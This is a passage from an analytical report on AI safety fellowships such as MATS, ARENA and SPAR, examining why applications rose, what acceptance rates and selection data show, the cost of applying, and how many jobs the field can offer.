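Grants could also have raised applications indirectly. BlueDot received $25.6 million in 2025, and some people who take its courses go on to apply for fellowships. Two hundred extra applicants would be a tiny share of the students on a large free online course, but they would account for ARENA's entire rise between the seventh and eighth rounds. BlueDot's growth is therefore still a plausible explanation for that rise, and counting the ARENA applicants who had taken a BlueDot course would test it.

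ARENA's funding is a weaker explanation. Open Philanthropy gave it £245,895 in 2024 and more than three times as much in 2025, but applications to ARENA fell between the first and second rounds of 2025.

### Advertising and shorter forms

MATS tried to reach new people for summer 2026 by sponsoring NeurIPS and podcast episodes, such as The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, and by writing to academic mailing lists, including one for computational linguistics researchers.

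Applying also became quicker. One applicant for winter 2026 spent four hours on the general form and 22 hours on the whole process, including 13 on applications to particular streams (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). The shortened form for summer 2026 took most people one to two hours. Someone who hears about MATS on a podcast is much more likely to apply if it takes an evening rather than a weekend.

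This is probably the best explanation for any rise in first forms at MATS that summer. It doesn't explain the 48% rise in finished applications for winter 2026, because Kidd described the advertising as having only just begun in January. It also doesn't explain any rise at ARENA, which didn't change its form and advertised only through narrow channels. MATS's publicity may still have brought ARENA some applicants, since a listener who looks up one programme soon finds the others.

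### Forecasts and books

Kairos and Constellation credit three publications and AI models' growing abilities with moving AI safety towards the mainstream. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could match human experts within a few years. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, told a month-by-month story in which companies automate their own research and may lose control of the resulting AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, argued that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone.

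In one respect, the book is a better explanation than the model releases. It argued that AI was dangerous and that there was little time to act, so a reader who was convinced would have a reason to change career, while a new model can impress people without worrying them. The book also came out two weeks before ARENA opened its seventh round, which drew 32% more applications than the sixth.

The other dates fit less well. MATS received its fewest applications three months after *Situational Awareness* came out. *AI 2027* came out about halfway through the application window for MATS's summer 2025 round, in which applications grew 23%, and two months before ARENA's weakest round. If these works affected applications, they did so slowly, as the model and agent releases may have.

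It may not be possible to separate the effect of *AI 2027* on applications from the effect of the model releases. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on coding agents becoming good enough to do AI research, which was easier for readers to believe after they had watched an agent fix a bug.

### A weak market for junior programmers

Applications may have risen because other jobs disappeared. Agents can now do much of the work that employers used to give to junior staff, and a new graduate who can't find a programming job has good reason to apply for a paid fellowship, especially one that may lead to a job at an AI company. If this explanation is right, most of the new applicants may have cared little about AI safety beforehand.

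People with bachelor's degrees didn't drive the growth, although they should have if this were the main cause. The following estimates for the two winter rounds combine MATS's application totals with its figures on education.

| Highest qualification | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | About 330 | About 450 | 36% |
| Master's degree | About 300 | About 470 | 56% |
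| Doctorate | About 210 | About 360 | 72% |

The number of applicants with doctorates grew twice as fast as the number with only a bachelor's degree. The figures for summer 2026 are too incomplete to show whether this continued.

ARENA's participants changed in a similar way. The seventh round included seven software engineers and six full-time students below doctoral level. The eighth had one software engineer, two such students and eight doctoral students. However, these counts include only the people ARENA accepted, and the programmes together could have rejected thousands of programmers. ARENA also pays nothing, so it should appeal less to people who mainly need an income.

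The argument is stronger if it also includes job losses among scientists, civil servants and staff at technology companies, some of whom have decades of experience. Those losses could explain the growth among applicants with doctorates, which a shortage of junior programming jobs can't.

### Applications written with AI

Language models have made it much easier to write a passable application. Someone can paste in a CV and a list of questions and have 600 words on their research interests a minute later. If enough people do this, applications rise even if the number of people who seriously want a place stays the same.

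In summer 2026, MATS checked applications for AI-written text with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. It flagged about half of the essays on technical governance and about a third of those on empirical research.

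In the most extreme case, none of the 772 would have applied without a model's help. Removing them leaves about 1,430 applicants, slightly fewer than MATS had the previous summer, so AI writing could in principle account for the whole rise. But many of the 772 surely would have applied anyway and used a model to save time or tidy up their English. Pangram can also wrongly flag people who write in a second language and edit with a tool like Grammarly. Some applicants in 2025 used AI too, so subtracting only the 2026 ones exaggerates the change.

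On the question with the most answers, mentors ranked 5% of applicants whose answers were flagged, compared with 10% of those whose answers looked human. This could be because AI brought in less serious candidates, or because good candidates let a model write dull answers for them. Mentors still ranked some of the flagged applicants, so they can't all have been less serious.

AI writing is a weaker explanation for the rise in applications when applicants must also take tests. The applicant who spent 22 hours on the winter 2026 round spent five of those hours on a coding test and a work test, and Kidd said the coding tests detect AI use. Finished applications for that round still rose by 48%. AI writing is a stronger explanation for ARENA's total of 571, which probably counts initial forms submitted before any coding test.

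Unlike the other explanations, AI writing and the weak job market may themselves be results of the new models. An agent released in November could make one person worried enough about AI to apply, put a second out of a job and write a third person's application. Kidd suggests a fourth possibility, that coding agents lower the technical skill people need to contribute. Someone who had ruled themselves out as a poor programmer might then apply. All four applications would follow the release, but only the first would be due to increased worry about AI.

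### What entrants say prompted them

The most direct evidence that a release led people to apply is Kairos's report that many SPAR applicants mention Claude Mythos. The report fits the timing of the rise in SPAR applications, and it comes from the organisation that reads them. But Kairos hasn't said how many applicants mentioned Mythos, or whether applicants in earlier rounds mentioned the newest model at the time just as often.

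In one set of interviews, 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety, with 15 years' experience on average, gave reasons less tied to current events. They described a fear of catastrophe, a wish to use their skills on something important, and a sense of responsibility that had grown with parenthood or with working close to the technology. Five linked the wider interest among their peers to growing public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they were already following the field closely and don't represent the thousands of younger applicants.

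ARENA's surveys give an indirect hint. Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them was 8.3 out of 10 before the seventh round and 7.4 before the eighth. People newly interested in AI safety would plausibly be less sure. But eight of the 26 people who finished the eighth round were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships, and others were doctoral researchers considering a move from a different science. The drop could come from these researchers, who had more to give up.

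People's explanations of why they applied are also unreliable. Someone who has read about AI risk for three years and applies just after trying a new agent may credit the agent, even though they might never have applied without the reading. Applicants also want to sound informed, and mentioning the latest model on the application form is an easy way to do that. The forms also leave out people who had the same experience and didn't apply.

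### Data that could separate the explanations

Programmes already hold much of the information needed. MATS asks applicants how long they have been engaged with AI safety, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. The summer 2026 answers would show whether an unusual number of applicants became engaged in the weeks after the late-2025 agents were released. If most had been interested for two years or more, a recent release could at most have prompted them to apply sooner. About a quarter of that round's applicants had applied to MATS before, so their interest was not new.

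MATS could measure the effect of its advertising too. The link it sent to computational linguists contained a tag identifying the mailing list, and similar tags on other notices would show how many applicants each one brought in. Subtracting those applicants from the summer 2026 total would make the comparison with 2025 fairer. If MATS still has the essays from 2024 and 2025, it could run Pangram on them to see how much AI writing had increased.

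Daily application counts would be better than totals for detecting a quick response, though the rush before each deadline would hide most smaller effects. *AI 2027* was published in the middle of a MATS application window, so applications in the days before and after could be compared with the same days in other rounds. Anthropic may have the most useful data, since people can now apply to its fellowship at any time. A spike in its applications in the week after a release, far from any cohort's deadline, would be hard to attribute to a larger grant or a book.

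The job market and AI writing tools should also have raised applications to fellowships unrelated to AI, such as those in public health or climate policy. Comparing those fellowships with AI safety programmes would help separate these two causes from concern about AI. If the unrelated fellowships saw the same rise in early 2026 as ARENA did, concern about AI would explain much less of the growth.

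## What acceptance rates show about demand and selection

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than one applicant in 20. But people apply to several programmes at once and try again after a rejection, so an applicant's chance of getting into at least one is higher than any single rate suggests. A low rate is also poor evidence that a programme picks the best candidates. MATS's records show that its process finds people its mentors want to take, but that applications only weakly predict how well those people do in the programme.

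### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

Until summer 2025, each stream at MATS reviewed its own applicants. By summer 2026, MATS had moved to a central process in which language models did the early scoring and mentors chose from the remaining applicants. The numbers below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | Who or what decided | People | Share of all applicants |
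|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the first form | – | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | A language model, checking for a minimum standard | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | Language-model scores, with a cut-off set by MATS | 804 | 36.5% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | Mentors | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | Mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | Mentors' rankings and the number of places | 126 | 5.7% |

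The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on the waiting list. About two-thirds of the 2,077 applicants who got no offer were eliminated before the mentors' stage, so most rejections were based on scores from language models. Applicants who reached the mentors had much better odds, with 16% receiving an offer.

On the Empirical track, the most popular, a language model graded each applicant's materials against a rubric, and MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4. Research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS counted research skills in full if the applicant's experience closely matched the streams they were interested in, at 85% if it was in a neighbouring area, and at 60% if it was further away. A biologist with a 4 for research, counted at 60%, and a 3 for technical and soft skills would score 2.7, while someone with closely matching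 experience and a 3 in each category would score 3.

Applicants with lower scores could still reach the mentors. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that about a third of the Empirical applicants who reached them came from the bottom three-fifths of scores. Some advanced by special routes. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS advanced 14 people because of their coding tests, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the usual way. They also ranked eight of 14 people in Neel Nanda's training group who had failed the second stage, mostly through Nanda's own process. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the score misses some people whom mentors want.

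A language model also recommended for or against each applicant for particular streams. Streams almost never ranked applicants it had marked "reject", and they ranked only about 3% of those it had marked "advance". The first result is only limited evidence that the model judged applicants well, because mentors may have seen its recommendations and many of the weaker applicants never reached the mentors.

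### Rates at different programmes

Programmes rarely calculate their acceptance rates in the same way, so the table gives the numerator and denominator where they are known.

| Programme and round | Accepted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | – | Applicants in the first open round | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 fellows | First forms | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 fellows | 1,454 finished applications | 6.7% |
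| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,203 first forms | 5.7% |
| ARENA, sixth round | 31 selected | About 280 applications | 11% |
| ARENA, seventh round | 34 selected | About 370 applications | 9% |
| ARENA, eighth round | 35 selected | 571 applications | 6% |
| Pivotal, typical round | – | – | About 3% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | People accepted to any project | People who applied | About 18% |
| SPAR, latest round of 2026 | 500 expected | 6,000 applications | 8% |

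ARENA also gives a figure of 30 offers for the eighth round, which would lower the acceptance rate from 6.1% to 5.3%. Counting only the 27 people who started would lower it to 4.7%. For the seventh round, ARENA reports about 370 applications for 30 places, or about 8%.

The 18% figure for SPAR comes from yeedrag, an applicant who got in that autumn. It fits SPAR's published rates, which range from 13% to 33% depending on how many projects people applied to. SPAR also said in a forum comment that it received about 1,500 applications in one round, but didn't say which. If it was autumn 2025, the 309 participants that season were about 21% of applicants, not far from yeedrag's figure.

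yeedrag recalls hearing during the selection process that ERA interviewed about 3% of applicants in its final round and made offers to 1%. This is one person's memory, but the 1% offer rate is at the bottom of the 1% to 5% range that Pivotal gives for programmes like its own.

In a late 2025 comment under Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, one of Pivotal's organisers guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed largely constant for about two years because places had grown along with interest. The organiser gave Pivotal's own growth as an example, and thought that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional but that the standard for the last person admitted had hardly changed.

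MATS filled places equal to about 7.6% of completed applications in summer 2024, and 6.7% in both summer 2025 and the following winter. ARENA selected 9% to 10% of applicants in early 2025 and 9% that autumn. The programmes diverged in 2026. ARENA's rate fell by a third because applications rose while the number of places stayed the same. SPAR's rate probably fell too, from about 14% in spring (an estimate based on its number of projects) to 8%, even though it took on many more people. MATS may have become slightly easier to get into, as it planned places for 5.4% of the people who submitted a first form for summer 2026, compared with 4.3% a year earlier.

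### Why low rates overstate unmet demand

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme accepts 5% of its applicants. Each makes 50 offers, for a total of 250. If every offer goes to a different person, 25% of the applicants get a place, five times the acceptance rate of any single programme. Only 750 people receive no offer, although the programmes send 4,750 rejections in total.

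At most a quarter of the 1,000 applicants could get a place, and fewer will get an offer in the first round because some people will receive several. If the five programmes chose independently of one another, about 226 people would get at least one offer. If all five wanted the same 50 people, only those 50 would get offers at first, and the programmes would have to fill the other 200 places from their waiting lists.

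One applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. MATS and MARS, a mostly online programme for students, turned yeedrag down. Both would count yeedrag as a rejected applicant, even though three other programmes had offered places. SPAR also sent a rejection at first, but made an offer after two mentors who wanted to accept the application asked what had happened.

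MATS's records for winter 2026 suggest that many of its applicants have other options. At least 117 people received offers, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, but the cohort had 87 fellows, so around 30 people with offers didn't take up a place that winter. Some may have postponed, and others probably chose another fellowship or a job.

Rejected applicants can also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about 26% of the pool but 46% of everyone ranked. They may have improved or learned to write better applications, or the weaker ones may not have tried again. MATS's commentary attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages, but it was still large among people who reached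 the mentors. In the Empirical track, streams ranked 26% of the returning applicants who got that far and 15% of the new ones, although their average scores were nearly the same.

Returning MATS applicants did no worse than new ones. This counts against the common argument about hiring that acceptance rates are low mainly because good candidates are quickly accepted and leave the pool, while weak ones keep applying everywhere. The argument may still apply to people who send dozens of applications to different programmes, since MATS's form asked only about previous applications to MATS.

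Low rates can also overstate demand because some people apply on a whim, particularly when the first form takes only an hour, and would not accept an offer that meant moving to Berkeley for three months. But a low rate can hide demand too, because people who see a figure of 3% may decide not to apply. Pivotal wrote its application guide partly because it worried about losing promising candidates this way.

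### How well the selection process picks

Scores on MATS's coding test predicted admission fairly well. In the winter 2024–25 round, a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected applicant about 71% of the time. The figure was 70% in the next cohort and 78% in the one after. A test unrelated to admission would give 50%.

Scores on the same test were almost unrelated to how fellows then performed. Mentors rated their fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The correlation between coding scores and the average of these ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts. Each calculation included only 57 to 71 fellows, so no single figure is precise, but together they make a positive relationship unlikely among the people MATS admitted.

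Other parts of the application did somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that coding scores, education, skills and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores together explained 8%, 34% or 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Its commentary puts the figure below 25%, which doesn't match the table. A quarter may still be a fair upper estimate, because using many features with a sample of only 55 to 67 people makes a prediction look better than it would be for a new cohort. The rest of the variation presumably comes from things like the project, how well the fellow and mentor get on, and chance. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor.

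Coding ability may still matter in a fellowship despite these results, because mentors rated only people who had been through selection, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The average applicant scores about 540 out of 600 on the coding test, according to yeedrag, and people have got in with 480. If almost everyone admitted can code well enough for the work, small differences in their scores won't matter much. The test could still be good at identifying people who would struggle, since they would be rejected and never appear in the mentors' ratings.

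Selection also distorts the comparison. People admitted with weak coding scores usually have another strength, such as an excellent research record, while those with perfect scores can get in with less. Among those admitted, weaker coders therefore tend to be stronger in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill or even make it look harmful.

The apparent accuracy of MATS's main score depends on which applicants are compared. Among all Empirical applicants in summer 2026, an applicant ranked by a stream had a higher score than an unranked one 82% of the time. Among only those who reached the mentors, the figure fell to 68%. Part of the drop occurs because most low scorers never had a chance to be ranked, which inflates the first figure. But removing the weakest applicants also leaves a group that varies less, which makes its members harder to tell apart by score. The score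 also had no clear relationship with performance on a take-home test designed by Anthropic, but only 87 people took that test, and they were a highly selected group.

MATS's overview of the analyses recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. This makes sense if the test is used to choose among strong candidates, but it goes beyond the evidence if the test is used to screen out weak ones. A better reason to drop it comes from MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, which found that a new version of the test in summer 2026 added little information beyond the main score. MATS nevertheless kept a coding test for winter 2027.

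A fairer study would include some applicants whom MATS would normally reject. MATS could offer a few places at random to applicants just below its cut-off and compare their ratings with those of people just above it. It took a small step towards this by advancing 14 people for their coding scores, and the ratings of any who became fellows would be worth examining.

### The dispute over participant quality

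In 2025 Ryan Kidd said, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had very obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. Habryka accepted that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers, but claimed that half of them couldn't really explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

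Kidd pointed to the fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3%, and said coding scores, job placements and mentors' ratings had all risen. MATS had also become choosier about mentors, accepting 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022.

The acceptance rate doesn't help Kidd much. Habryka worried that, as competition grows, more applicants learn to look good on whatever MATS measures. One would expect the rate to fall if that were happening, but also if MATS were choosing from a larger and better pool, so a falling rate doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

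Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted machine learning skill above all else. Kidd agreed that many mentors cared mainly about how well a fellow carried out research, and thought this was good. Much of their dispute is therefore about what makes a good fellow. Habryka could be disappointed by someone who runs excellent experiments but has no view on which ones matter, while Kidd could consider that person a success.

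Someone who took part in both an early cohort and the summer 2025 one held a view between these two. Most people in the 2025 cohort were very concerned about the risk, but some seemed never to have thought much about it. The participant guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer outstanding people, though the earlier cohort had also had more very weak ones.

Mentors' ratings, from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, give only limited support to either side.

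| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The first three cohorts had finished by the time Kidd and Habryka argued, and their ratings were flat. Kidd was therefore wrong to say that ratings had consistently risen, at least over that period. Ratings didn't fall either, which they might have done if fellows had become obviously worse. The next cohort's ratings were the highest yet. That could be a real improvement, but both winter cohorts were rated higher than the summer cohorts before them. Ratings rose slightly between the two winters and barely changed between the summers.

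Ratings would also stay flat if mentors compared fellows with the standard they had come to expect. A mentor who gives a typical fellow 7 out of 10 may keep doing so as the typical fellow gets better or worse. The series also starts in 2024, so it can't be used to compare recent fellows with the small cohorts of 2022 and 2023, when many participants had been interested in AI safety for years.

The ratings are a particularly poor test of Habryka's claim about understanding. Knowledge of AI safety is only one of the four things mentors rate, and a rise in research execution could hide a fall in safety knowledge. Mentors also don't separate the four well. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60% to 69% of the variation in their scores to a single overall impression. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments will tend to give high marks for safety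 knowledge too.

Some other data fits Habryka's account. In summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for both AI safety knowledge and commitment, with a correlation of −0.33 in each case. But selection alone could have produced this pattern, if MATS admitted some people for their coding and others for their understanding of the risks. The link with safety knowledge had also disappeared by winter 2026. In summer 2026, the length of applicants' involvement in AI safety barely improved predictions of whom the streams would rank, which suggests that mentors gave it little extra weight.

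Participants could also have become less knowledgeable on average even if selection worked well. One commenter pointed out that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had mostly applied to the early rounds, so they were bound to make up a smaller share of later, larger cohorts. The number of well-informed fellows could still have grown. For example, if their share fell from half of a cohort of 50 to a third of a cohort of 90, their number would rise from 25 to 30.

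MATS could easily test this dispute in future by asking every cohort the same few questions at the end of the programme, such as why training might give an AI system a drive to seek power. Someone could then grade the answers without knowing which year they came from. The participant who attended both an early cohort and the summer 2025 one proposed a similar test for applicants, without internet access or language models. It would work at least as well for fellows, because they no longer need to rehearse answers to win a place.

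### What applying costs

Yeedrag kept a record of the time each application took.

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2026 | 22 | No offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 9 | Offer |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, internship | 3 | Still waiting |

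The applications took 61 hours in total, or about a week and a half of full-time work, counting the two-hour coding test shared by MATS and Astra only once. The longest application was unsuccessful. The application to ERA, which may have had the lowest acceptance rate of the seven programmes, took an afternoon.

Much of the time spent applying goes on answers for particular mentors, and these answers don't always help. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 describes writing answers for 13 mentors and getting interviews with three. The applicant accepted an offer from a different mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer.

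Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 spent an estimated 13,000 hours on the round, or roughly 100 hours for every offer, assuming everyone spent one to two hours on the first form and the 804 people who reached the mentors spent another 12 hours each on essays. This rough estimate leaves out tests and interviews. The time required helps explain why MATS might let a language model reject people early, since an applicant with no real chance then loses an evening instead of several days.

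Pivotal's guide tries to work out when a 3.5% chance is worth taking. It treats an application as a bet:

Expected value = chance of acceptance × (pay + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of what one learns by applying − cost of the time

In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of being accepted. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in pay and expenses, plus £8,000 for things like contacts and the good the work might do. That is £12,500 more than the alternative, part-time work worth £3,000. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour, and Pivotal adds £10 for what the applicant learns. The expected value of applying is therefore 2% of £12,500, plus £10, minus £80, or £180.

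Applying is less worthwhile for a professional with a 10% chance of acceptance and a job worth £16,000 over the same period. If the programme's other benefits are worth £10,000 and the application takes three hours, valued at £60 an hour, the expected loss is £20. If the application takes two hours, the expected gain is £40. The undergraduate would break even with a 0.6% chance of acceptance, while the professional would need about 11% for the three-hour application. Whether to apply therefore depends much more on what a person would give up than on the programme's acceptance rate.

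The model's weak point is the value of other benefits, which applicants have to invent and which makes up more than half of the fellowship's value in both examples. An applicant who had told Pivotal that low acceptance rates were demotivating also objected that many people are already making as many applications as they can, so one more takes the place of another with better odds. The applicant added that rejections without feedback teach people very little and wear them down, and that chances are probably very uneven, with a few applicants likely to get in and most having almost no chance.

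MATS's figures strongly support the last objection. In summer 2026, streams ranked 29% of the Empirical applicants with scores in the top fifth and 1% of those in the bottom fifth, so the average rate of 5.7% describes few applicants' chances. Pivotal agrees that the average is a poor guide and suggests that applicants compare themselves with past fellows. In response to the other points, its organiser said that people who hate applying can place a higher value on their time, and that what someone does during the fellowship matters far more than a few hours spent applying. Pivotal later shortened its application, so that the main form takes most people under an hour and each mentor's section takes 15 to 30 minutes.

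Better rejection letters could make failed applications more useful to applicants. In 2026 a fellowship organiser who had received many rejections collected letters from 26 organisations. Nearly all of them encouraged people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. Some letters contained almost no advice. ML4Good had seven versions for different kinds of applicant, and MATS sent different letters at different stages. One person who reached the final stage at MATS got long feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model.

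The organiser proposed that every programme use at least two rejection letters, one for applicants who narrowly missed a place and one for those who needed much more preparation. Programmes could also refer the first group directly to other programmes. Commenters liked the idea but pointed out that individual feedback takes a lot of staff time, and that in some countries a careless explanation could expose an employer to a discrimination claim.

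Telling applicants that they came close should be easy, at least for MATS, which already knows which 63 people were on its waiting list and which 330 others its streams tested or interviewed. Telling people that they are far from ready is riskier. MATS's own data shows that applications are a poor guide to later performance, so some of the people told this would have done well.

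## How many entrants the field could employ and supervise

By 2026, full-time AI safety fellowships were training roughly 1,000 people a year, not counting SPAR's part-timers. Employers in the field probably had between 400 and 1,000 openings a year, and fellows had to compete for them with experienced people from elsewhere. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many people already work in AI safety.

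### Counting the people at work

The most detailed head count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with two half-time staff counted as one. About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 in technical research and 100 in other work.

The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent staff between them. It lists 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR and 30 at Google DeepMind. The organisations were found using Google and an AI research tool, and the staff numbers are guesses at how many people worked full-time on safety, based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications.

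Readers soon pointed out that the list was missing people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it covers only staff at self-described AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work. Even the researcher's own centre was listed with 10 FTEs when it had about 18. The researcher added that many Chinese groups were missing, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

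Some entries were too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, was listed with 25 people, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The author accepted most of these points and offered to add organisations and lower the Leverhulme figure.

One commenter estimated that the true number for 2025 was 50% to 100% higher than the author's figure. The author's figures for past years had gone up between the 2022 and 2025 versions, which suggested that people often work in the field for years before anyone counts them. The author replied that part of the increase came from a change in the model, so the commenter's correction is probably too large. Still, Kairos and Constellation write of "a few thousand researchers", which would be several times the technical count, without explaining how they know.

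The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The author fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. But the author had no staff numbers for earlier years, and so assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. This inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. For example, the model has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. It also has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, while a reader who was around then remembered at most 30.

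Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates gives growth of 26% a year for technical work, but this overstates growth because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, was doubling. If all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers on the list belonged to a team that tripled, that team would add 80 jobs in a year. Growth of 21% across all 67 organisations would add only 127 jobs. Either a few employers account for most of the hiring, or the field is growing faster than 21%.

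The count doesn't appear to have been updated for 2026. At the same growth rates, the field would have had about 730 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs by autumn 2026.

### Safety papers

A second measure, the number of published papers, has grown much faster. One project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It counted 370 AI safety papers from 2024 and 744 from 2025. Their share of all papers rose from 4.2% in 2024 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

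The number of safety papers therefore doubled in a year when technical staff grew by about a fifth, according to the head count's curve. This is probably because most of the authors work outside the organisations the head count covers. The project obtained the full text of 954 papers from 2026 and found a link to a known safety organisation or funder for only 150 of them. It will have missed some links, but the gap is large enough to support the complaint that the head count leaves out academics.

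The growth in papers can overstate the growth in researchers, because researchers may be writing more papers each, and some may have moved to a fashionable topic without changing their work very much. The boundary between safety and general reliability research is also blurry, and a language model classified the papers from their abstracts. The extra papers are better evidence that the head count is too low than that employers have hundreds of unnoticed vacancies. They do help entrants seeking doctoral places, since a professor who has started publishing on safety can supervise students in it.

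### Fellows trained and jobs added

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, faster than applications from would-be fellows, while the number of researchers at work was growing by a factor of only 1.25. By January 2026 Kidd had lowered the figure for mentors to about 1.5. The figure of 1.25 isn't independent of the 2025 head count, since Kidd credited it in January to the person who compiled that count.

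If applications grow by 50% a year and the workforce by 25%, the number of applicants per working researcher rises by a fifth each year. That makes it harder to get in, but it doesn't show whether people who finish a fellowship can find work. For that, one has to compare the number of fellows with the number of openings, which takes several assumptions:

- Fellowships had 2,000 research places in 2026, the low end of Kairos and Constellation's estimate.
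- Leaving out SPAR's 840 part-time places gives 1,160.
- About 11% of those fellows go on to another fellowship, as in the alumni data below, which leaves about 1,030.
- Three-quarters of the rest want a job in the field within a year, or about 775 people. This is a guess.
- The field grows by 25% a year, and another 10% of its staff leave and need replacing. The 10% is also a guess.

| Size of the field | Openings a year | Fellows per opening, if fellows can fill all of them | Fellows per opening, if half go to other people |
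|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100, as in the head count | 385 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2,200, if the count is half the true figure | 770 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,000, if "a few thousand" is right | 1,050 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The last column is more realistic, since employers say they want experienced people and many openings are for senior staff. On these assumptions, there were 1.5 to 4 fellows for each job they could hope to get. If only half of fellows wanted a job in the field, the range would be 1 to 2.7.

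The calculation leaves out some destinations, such as doctorates, grants for independent research and fellows' own start-ups, which reduce competition. It also leaves out competitors, including SPAR participants who want full-time work and fellows from earlier years who are still looking. A surplus of fellows seems likely, but its size is very uncertain and could be quite small if the head count is badly wrong.

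### Where fellows go next

If there were several fellows for every job, many might take a second fellowship while they waited. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and finds that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | Alumni in the dataset | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
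|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The dataset's compiler was surprised that over a tenth of alumni took another fellowship, since all nine programmes are meant to lead more or less straight to a job. One reader found this unremarkable because a fellowship pays someone to change career under a mentor, and some people need six months for that instead of three. The records don't show which of these alumni needed more training and which couldn't find work.

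MATS alumni seem to move on fastest, but the MATS extension acts as a second fellowship, which probably removes much of the need to go elsewhere. ERA looks more like a stepping stone, since twice as many of its alumni go on to another fellowship as arrive from one.

The figures also cast some doubt on the idea that ARENA and SPAR are the standard route to MATS. Of 218 MATS alumni, the compiler found 13 who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven who had moved between ARENA and MATS. Many of these alumni took part before SPAR reached its present size, so the route may be more common among recent fellows. Across the whole dataset, most fellows came from outside the fellowship system.

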